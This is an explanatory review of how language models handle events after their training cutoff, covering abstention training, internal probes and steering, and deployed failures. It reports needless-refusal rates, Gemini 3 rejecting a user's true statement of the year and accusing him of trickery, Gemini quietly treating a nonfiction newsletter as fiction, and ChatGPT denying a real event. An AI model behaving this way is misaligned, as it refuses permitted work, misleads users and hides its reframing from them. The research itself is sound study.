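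Zheng and colleagues do not give an overall rate of needless refusal for the trained models, but their accuracy figures set an upper limit. With the full method, Llama failed to correctly answer 26% of the questions about taught events, so it needlessly declined at most 26%. The limits are 35% for OLMo and 21% for Gemma. The real rates are probably lower, since some of those failures were wrong answers. Accuracy on existing knowledge fell in all three models, by about two percentage points or less on a set of questions about mostly obscure facts.

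The unfamiliar events used to train abstention were of the same general types as the taught ones, such as another disaster or tournament. The models were not tested on whether they would also abstain on other types, such as a company merger or a scientific discovery. The published abstention rates also combine events inside the 2030–2035 window, events after it and missing details. Separate rates would show how much the models relied on the date, and the rate for unfamiliar events inside the window would best show whether they could recognise a missing fact.

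## Signals inside the network

A model that fabricates an answer may still contain some sign that it lacks the fact. Researchers look for such signs in the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce. They have found signals that affect whether a model answers, but most of the evidence concerns unfamiliar names and unanswerable questions, and very little concerns events after a training cutoff.

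### Reading a signal and changing it

To train a linear probe, researchers record a model's activations for many questions and label each question, for instance by whether the model answered it correctly. They then fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label. If the probe also predicts the label for new questions, the activations contain information about it.

The information a probe reads from the network may come from the wording of the question. If every question a model gets wrong mentions 2026, a probe can predict the errors by detecting the year. A fair test compares the probe with a program that sees only the question's text.

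A model may also compute useful information that has no effect on its answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an extreme case. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, judged whether sentences followed from a set of premises. It answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe separated the valid sentences from the invalid ones with a score of 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sentences themselves explain some of the probe's success, but not all of it, since a probe scored only 0.817 without the premises.

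To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes. They can steer the model by adding a direction to its activations as it runs, or they can remove the direction. Van Adrichem and colleagues similarly swapped values along the direction that separates past from future years. A good experiment also includes random directions as a comparison, because any large change can disrupt a network.

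A sparse autoencoder helps researchers find directions worth testing. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time:

activations ≈ baseline + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it, so its label is an interpretation that still needs testing.

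### A signal for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they calculated

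separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

The researchers reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. For both known and unknown names, they scored each feature on four types of name and chose the one with the highest minimum score, so that it would work for all four. The chosen "unknown" feature responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

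The researchers then strengthened the "unknown" feature in the assistant version of the smaller model, which made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's parameters greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly, but led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature also made parts of the network that retrieve facts attend less to the name, so it seems to interfere with recall as well as encourage refusal.

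The autoencoder learned these features from the base model. Pretraining may therefore produce a familiarity signal that post-training connects to abstention. This would explain how a base model can represent a name as unfamiliar and still write about it confidently.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. When a question names the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress these default features, and the model answers. When a question names the unknown "Michael Batkin", the default features stay active and the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model usually replied that Batkin plays chess.

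The evidence covers only a few models. Ferrando and colleagues repeated much of their work on Llama 3.1 8B, but strengthening its "known" feature did not reduce refusals. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, extends the steering to Arabic. The steering worked even where the model wrongly placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, so the signal can indicate familiarity even when the model has the fact wrong. Anthropic's account is based on a handful of prompts, and its interventions often had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

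### A familiar name with a missing fact

Familiarity with a name is an imperfect guide to whether a model knows a particular fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku made such an error when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The error appears to develop in four steps:

1. The question arrives while the features for declining are active by default.
2. Karpathy's name activates some of the features for familiar names.
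3. Those features suppress the tendency to decline, although the model has no reliable memory of a paper by Karpathy.
4. The model has to write a title, and it produces that of a famous paper in the right field by other people.

When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This supports the explanation, although it is a single case.

The same failure could be common after a training cutoff, because most news is about people, companies and places that were already well known. A question about who coaches a famous football club in 2027 contains a familiar name but asks for a fact the model cannot have learned. Neither study tested this, but the mechanism would make the model more likely to answer, perhaps with an earlier coach's name.

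Models may also have signals more specific than familiarity. In an earlier Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that helped separate wrong answers from right ones, with a score of 0.73. It also responded to sentences about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause remained under investigation. The model had answered every question in the right-wrong comparison, so any doubt the feature represented had not been enough to make it decline.

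### Why models answer when they could abstain

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a network that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They studied ten assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. One dataset includes questions that nobody can answer, and the other two include questions about passages that lack the necessary information.

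Before a model writes anything, it gives each possible first token a score. The researchers identified 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Cannot", and calculated

margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstention token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the most likely answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as the most likely abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average score of 0.811, so the models had some information about which questions were answerable.

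To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head, which moves information between tokens, and every feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them in another. They classified a part as promoting answers if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open.

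Between 2.0% and 11.8% of each network's parts met one of these conditions. The parts promoting answers tended to come earlier. Even on unanswerable questions that a model eventually declined, the margin rose through the first 80% of the layers and then dropped sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer when they should abstain because the signal for abstaining arrives late and is often too weak to reverse the earlier rise.

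The researchers tested this by amplifying each group of parts up to threefold. They also trained a small separate network to use the activity of both groups to decide whether to answer. Figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Condition | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Correct decisions |
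|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 29.6% | 32.0% | 69.2% |
| Answer-promoting parts amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% | about 68.6% |
| Abstention-promoting parts amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% | about 69.4% |
| Decision by the separate network | about 24.5% | 12.7% | 81.4% |

Amplifying either group changed how often the models answered but hardly changed how many decisions were correct. In Nelson and Narens's terms, amplification moved the threshold for answering without improving monitoring. Without amplification, the models also declined too many answerable questions, so a weak tendency to abstain explains only some of their errors.

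The separate network did better, which shows that the models' activations contained information that the models did not fully use in their own decisions. A similar network using randomly chosen parts got only about 69% of decisions right. The improvement carried over to two other datasets, where the separate network beat the models' own decisions in all 24 comparisons. But most of the gain in the original tests came from fewer needless abstentions, and the separate network still failed to abstain on about a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

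Removing parts of the circuit gave a less straightforward result. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts promoting abstention, the models more often switched from abstaining to answering than the reverse, as expected. But removing the parts promoting answers also caused many more switches to answering (31.7%) than to abstaining (3.4%). This removal reduced the margin's ability to separate the two kinds of question by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed random parts. The parts promoting answers are normally more active on answerable questions, so removing them also removes information about which questions are answerable.

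### When a model learned something

Activations can also contain information about when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with an invented one. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on six batches of these facts, one after another, each about different people. A probe fitted on some of these people classified others as coming from the first or the last batch with over 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

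In a version of the experiment with two batches, the researchers trained the model to state which batch a name came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the names left out of this extra training. A model can therefore learn to report a fact about its own training that would otherwise be visible only in its activations. The experiment does not show that models use this information without being taught to.

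The signal mainly reflects how recently the model trained on a name. When the researchers trained the model on an old batch again, the names in that batch moved to the "recent" end of the direction. Longer training on a batch had a similar effect. After 30 more rounds of training on all the batches mixed together, a probe could still tell the first batch from the last with about 63% accuracy.

This is different from detecting a training cutoff, because the order of training need not match the order of events. A model may be trained on text about a 2015 event after text about a 2023 event. The main comparison also involved only names that were already in the model's training data. Names that were not in the training data fell at the opposite end from the most recent ones, but this is again a signal about familiar names.

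Individual facts left a much weaker trace. In another experiment, the same people appeared in two batches, with different facts in each. Probes identified which batch a fact came from only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that signal. A missing fact about a well-known person would therefore be hard to detect this way.

### Estimating ability before answering

For practical use, a model needs a signal that is available before it writes a wrong answer. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) introduced Internal Confidence, a method that estimates whether a model can answer a question before it writes anything and needs no training examples. They ask the model whether it can answer accurately and calculate the probability of "Yes" from its activations. Normally only the last layer determines this probability, but Internal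 Confidence also calculates it for earlier layers and tokens and takes a weighted average. The last layer gets about 72% of the weight and the one before it about 27%, with a similar weighting for tokens.

The researchers tested the method on general knowledge, school science and mathematics questions. Its average score for separating questions a model could answer from those it couldn't was 0.598 for Phi-3-mini, 0.642 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.671 for Qwen2.5 14B. The ordinary probability of "Yes" scored 0.598, 0.555 and 0.609 on the same models. Even at its best, the method ranks a question the model can answer above one it can't only about two times in three.

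The method's main advantage is speed. On mathematics problems with the Qwen model, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that examine a written answer took between 10 and 181 seconds. The paper calls the method's score of 0.668 the best in that comparison, but its own results include a score of 0.685 for a method based on the probability of the whole answer. Such a quick estimate could still help an assistant decide when to search the web, if it also works for recent events.

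### Internal signals and spoken confidence

A few studies compare a model's internal signals with its stated confidence on the same questions. One of them, *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), tested whether several signals could predict when a model would fail to produce a target word. It reports that a probe and the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether it knew the word both predicted failure better than chance, but the rating the model gave in words did not reliably do so. The best predictors were disagreement among 20 sampled answers and the probability the model gave to its own answer being correct. Both beat the probe, so looking inside the network is not always better than analysing a model's outputs.

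A model's stated confidence can still be related to what it does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 four-option factual questions. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, then asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale. Later they repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The stated rating was worse than the probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict when a model would abstain even after the researchers accounted for the probability.

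Researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence questions. The model abstained less when they increased confidence and more when they decreased it, which is evidence that the signal influences the decision to abstain. However, they had defined high confidence partly by a low probability of abstaining, so the direction may also contain a direct preference for or against abstaining.

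In a related experiment on Gemma 4 31B, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) removed the part of the spoken-confidence direction that overlapped with answer probability. Steering towards low confidence along the remaining direction still increased abstention. A model's confidence rating may therefore reflect whether it is inclined to answer more than whether it knows the answer.

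### Tests on events after the cutoff

Only two of these studies directly test internal signals on material from after a model's cutoff. Ferrando and colleagues used the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, the cutoff they give for the models. The table shows how often each feature was active.

| Feature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 76% | 55% | 53% |
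| "Known" | 13.4% | 22% | 6% |

The models more often treated the titles as unfamiliar, but the "unknown" feature missed between a quarter and almost half of them. Some titles may have appeared in the training data as the names of older songs. The test also used new names, which this mechanism detects more easily than new facts about familiar names.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested more directly how a model responds to questions about events after its training cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of 488 post-cutoff questions. It declined none of the 296 pre-cutoff questions, about half of which were obscure, although it answered 156 of the 296 incorrectly. Almost all the post-cutoff questions named a year, and Kazei concludes that signs of a late date triggered the refusals, not uncertainty about the particular fact.

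The model answered most of the post-cutoff questions, so the year does not explain everything. A probe was 7.4 percentage points better than the best question-only method at predicting whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. The advantage was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which could be chance. The question-only methods used simple properties of the text, so the probe may have detected a subtler clue in the question. For Qwen, using the activations improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most three points, which could also be chance.

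Kazei then steered Qwen towards refusal. Steering could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third went on to decline the question. Supplying the opening word without changing the activations worked equally often. Steering the other way turned most refusals into fabricated answers but left correct answers unchanged. The direction therefore seems to control how the model begins its reply and to have little effect on the facts it can recall.

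## What has been seen in deployed systems

Most experiments so far test for fabrication, but the best-known reports from deployed products describe models denying real events. A user mentions something that happened after the model's training data ends, and the model replies that it did not happen. This denial is also a false claim to knowledge, because the model has no information either way.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

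The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, the day before Google released it. When he told the model that the year was 2025, it kept answering that it was 2024. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his account on X: "The model refused to believe me that it is 2025." According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), Karpathy offered articles and screenshots as proof, but the model rejected them and accused him of trying to trick it.

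Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model had no internet access at first and that its training data ran only through 2024. Once it could search Google, it accepted the date, expressed astonishment and apologised.

Some distrust of screenshots is reasonable, since users can fake them, but Karpathy's claim about the year was ordinary. Google's reported training cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro is January 2025, and nobody can talk to a finished model before its training data end. The model should therefore have expected the year to be 2025 or later before Karpathy offered any evidence.

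Other users have described the same assumption in routine work. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user noticed that the model's reasoning attributed some 2025 dates to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised for its error and then wrote that April 3, 2025 was "only about a year from now". *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a writer who asked Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it decided to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", which a user who saw only the edited newsletter might not have noticed.

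### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela. According to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, its reply attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, a search product built on language models, disputed "the premise of your question", so the question presumably assumed that the capture had happened. Claude and Google's chatbot handled the news correctly.

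The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a reported knowledge cutoff of September 2024, fifteen months before the raid, so *Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior". The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

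That is probably right, though the retest doesn't prove it. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading Barrett's query, OpenAI had apparently already fixed the problem, so the company may have changed something other than the model. Much more had also appeared online by January 5.

A chatbot can remain too uncertain even after a search finds the answer. Republic World (2026) asked four chatbots, "Has Donald Trump captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro?" Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture and cited sources. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but gave them too little weight, presenting the reports as speculative.

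The raid took place after ChatGPT's training cutoff, so its parameters held no record of it, and ChatGPT found no record elsewhere because it did not search. This does not explain why it denied the raid, since it could have replied that it had no information about one and that one might have taken place since its training. Marcus blames the denial on the nature of language models, which in his view lack a stable model of the world that they can revise. But Claude and Google's chatbot are also built on language models, so the technology does not make a denial inevitable once a product can search.

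### No record and no event

In both cases the model seems to have gone from "I have no record of this" to "this did not happen". The inference is sometimes sound. If someone claims that American forces captured a president in 2019, a model trained on text up to 2024 can reject the claim, because thousands of articles would have mentioned it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows when the inference works:

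new odds = old odds × P(no record | it happened) / P(no record | it did not happen)

For a major event well before the cutoff, the chance that the model has no record of it might be 1 in 1,000 if it happened and nearly 1 if it didn't. A missing record therefore divides the odds that the event happened by about 1,000. For an event after the cutoff, the model will have no record in either case, so the missing record doesn't change the odds.

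Those old odds can still be low. Foreign armies rarely capture sitting presidents, and false reports of wars are common, so some doubt from ChatGPT was justified. Certainty was not justified, and a question that treats the event as fact is weak evidence that something has happened. Doubt was less justified for Gemini 3, because a new year is not improbable.

Post-training may make this error more likely. Developers rightly want an assistant to dispute questions about invented institutes or scientific concepts. But a model has difficulty distinguishing a real event after its cutoff from an invented one, because neither is in its training data. A model that has learned to reject unfamiliar premises will therefore do well on invented things but wrongly reject true news. Tests that measure how often models decline to answer need to count these rejections separately, because denying that an event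 happened is different from declining to answer.

### How long ago training ended

To tell which side of the cutoff an event falls on, a model needs to know roughly when its training data end and how much time has passed since. Developers publish the cutoff date. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed two cutoff dates for each model, and Anthropic's model names include the version date.

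| Model | Knowledge most reliable through | Training data end | Version date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | January 2025 | March 2025 | August 5, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | September 29, 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | October 1, 2025 |

The model versions are dated two to four months after their training data end, and six to eight months after the end of the period their knowledge covers best. People then keep using them. An Anthropic help page from June 2026 still listed Claude Opus 3, whose training data end in August 2023, almost three years earlier.

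A model can use these figures to roughly estimate the present date. Suppose a developer releases a model four months after its training data end and people use it evenly for a year. Conversations with it take place four to sixteen months after the cutoff, or ten months on average. With no other clue, a model whose data end in July 2025 should guess that it is May 2026. If it also tends to place its own cutoff too early, as many models do, it should guess a later date.

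Anthropic's published cutoff dates are inconsistent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a spring 2026 version of its overview put reliable knowledge at August 2025 and the end of the training data at January 2026. The help page says that the model "was trained on data up until August 2025", the earlier of those dates, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 it gives July 2025, the later of that model's two dates. By October 2026 the overview showed a single date, June 2026, for all four models it compared, and referred readers to a separate page, the Transparency Hub, for the two cutoffs.

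The dates also help only the people who read them, unless the developer gives them to the model. Telling the model today's date only partly solves the problem, because van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model can repeat a date from its instructions and still treat that date as the future.

### Questions that leave out the year

People rarely state the year when they mean the present one, and models do not always infer it as a person would. In informal tests posted online, GPT-4.1 had to answer in one word whether Barack Obama was "still serving as president in December". It answered "Yes" with a probability close to 100%. Most people would take the question to mean last December, years after Obama left office in January 2017. The model did the same for other months and for George Washington. It also answered "Yes" when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. GPT-4o,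 Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning behaved similarly.

The model had the facts it needed here, because Obama's years in office are among the best-documented dates in any training data. It seems to have inferred the year from the rest of the question. It was certain that Nazis ruled Germany "on the 7th of December" but gave only a 20% chance of "yes" for the 12th. The tester guesses that December 7 suggested 1941, the year of the attack on Pearl Harbor. When Gemini reasoned about the mammoths, it considered whether they had lived through Decembers in general, and later whether one had lived in the last December before they died out, but it did not consider the most recent December.

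The behaviour looks worse when the model must answer in one word. In full sentences, GPT-4.1 usually made clear that it was describing the distant past, and a user could have corrected it. The tests were also few and unsystematic, but they suggest that one reason models misjudge later events is that they do not connect the question to the present, so nothing prompts them to account for how much may have changed since their training.

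### When a product decides to search

Web search can supply information missing from a model's parameters, but only if something triggers it. According to CJR, live search is slow and expensive, so chatbots do not run one for every question. An automated system, often called a router, uses the prompt and its context to determine whether the product needs extra tools. Companies do not disclose how their routers work, and they probably change them often. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask". Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question about Maduro as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computing power on it, which may have left it relying on old data.

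This arrangement can fail because the model or router may misjudge whether a search is needed. A question that mentions a raid unfamiliar to the model contains a clue that something new has happened, but "Who is the president of Venezuela?" offers no such clue, and the model already has an answer that was correct when its training ended.

A better rule would consider how quickly that kind of fact changes. Suppose that heads of government stay in office for five years on average and that a change is equally likely at any time. Fifteen months after the cutoff, the chance that a given country has a new one is

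1 − e^(−15/60) ≈ 22%

A router configured with the model's cutoff date could trigger a search for any question about who holds office, even if the name is familiar. The model would only need to recognise the type of question, without detecting a gap in its knowledge.

### Single conversations and repeated tests

The Gemini and Maduro cases show that widely used products can deny true events even when a search tool is available. They cannot show how often this happens, because people share conversations that amuse or alarm them and have little reason to post one in which a chatbot accepts the date. Outsiders usually cannot see the hidden instructions or the routing, and the product may have changed by the time anyone repeats the test.

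A single trial is also a poor measure of a product that behaves inconsistently. If a chatbot runs the necessary search 80% of the time, one trial will probably make it look reliable, but ten independent trials would all succeed only about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a 2026 test in which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, or about 70 rounds. For the first report, staff assessed several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, judging them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Timeliness covered both whether an answer was current and whether the model recognised that its knowledge might be out of date.

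Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or missed a later change to a policy or figure. Full Fact points out that this matters most when the facts concern people's rights or entitlements. These errors are harder to notice than the denial about Maduro, because the user gets a plausible old figure and no sign of a conflict. Retraining is unlikely to explain answers that change from one day to the next, like the one in the report's title. Different search results, a different routing decision or the randomness in how models choose words could each cause such changes, and an outside tester cannot easily tell which one did.

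Larger studies of chatbots' news answers do not isolate this problem. Tech.co's *Study* (2025) reports that the BBC tested chatbots in December 2024 and found significant issues in 51% of their answers, including some that named former office-holders as current ones. In the European Broadcasting Union's follow-up, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant issue in almost half. Both totals include poor sourcing and missing context, so they do not show how often chatbots gave outdated answers or denied true events.

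Making chatbots more willing to accept recent claims would not be enough either. In an analysis published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. A chatbot that accepted every recent report would have correctly accepted that President Maduro had been captured, but it would also have accepted many of these false claims.
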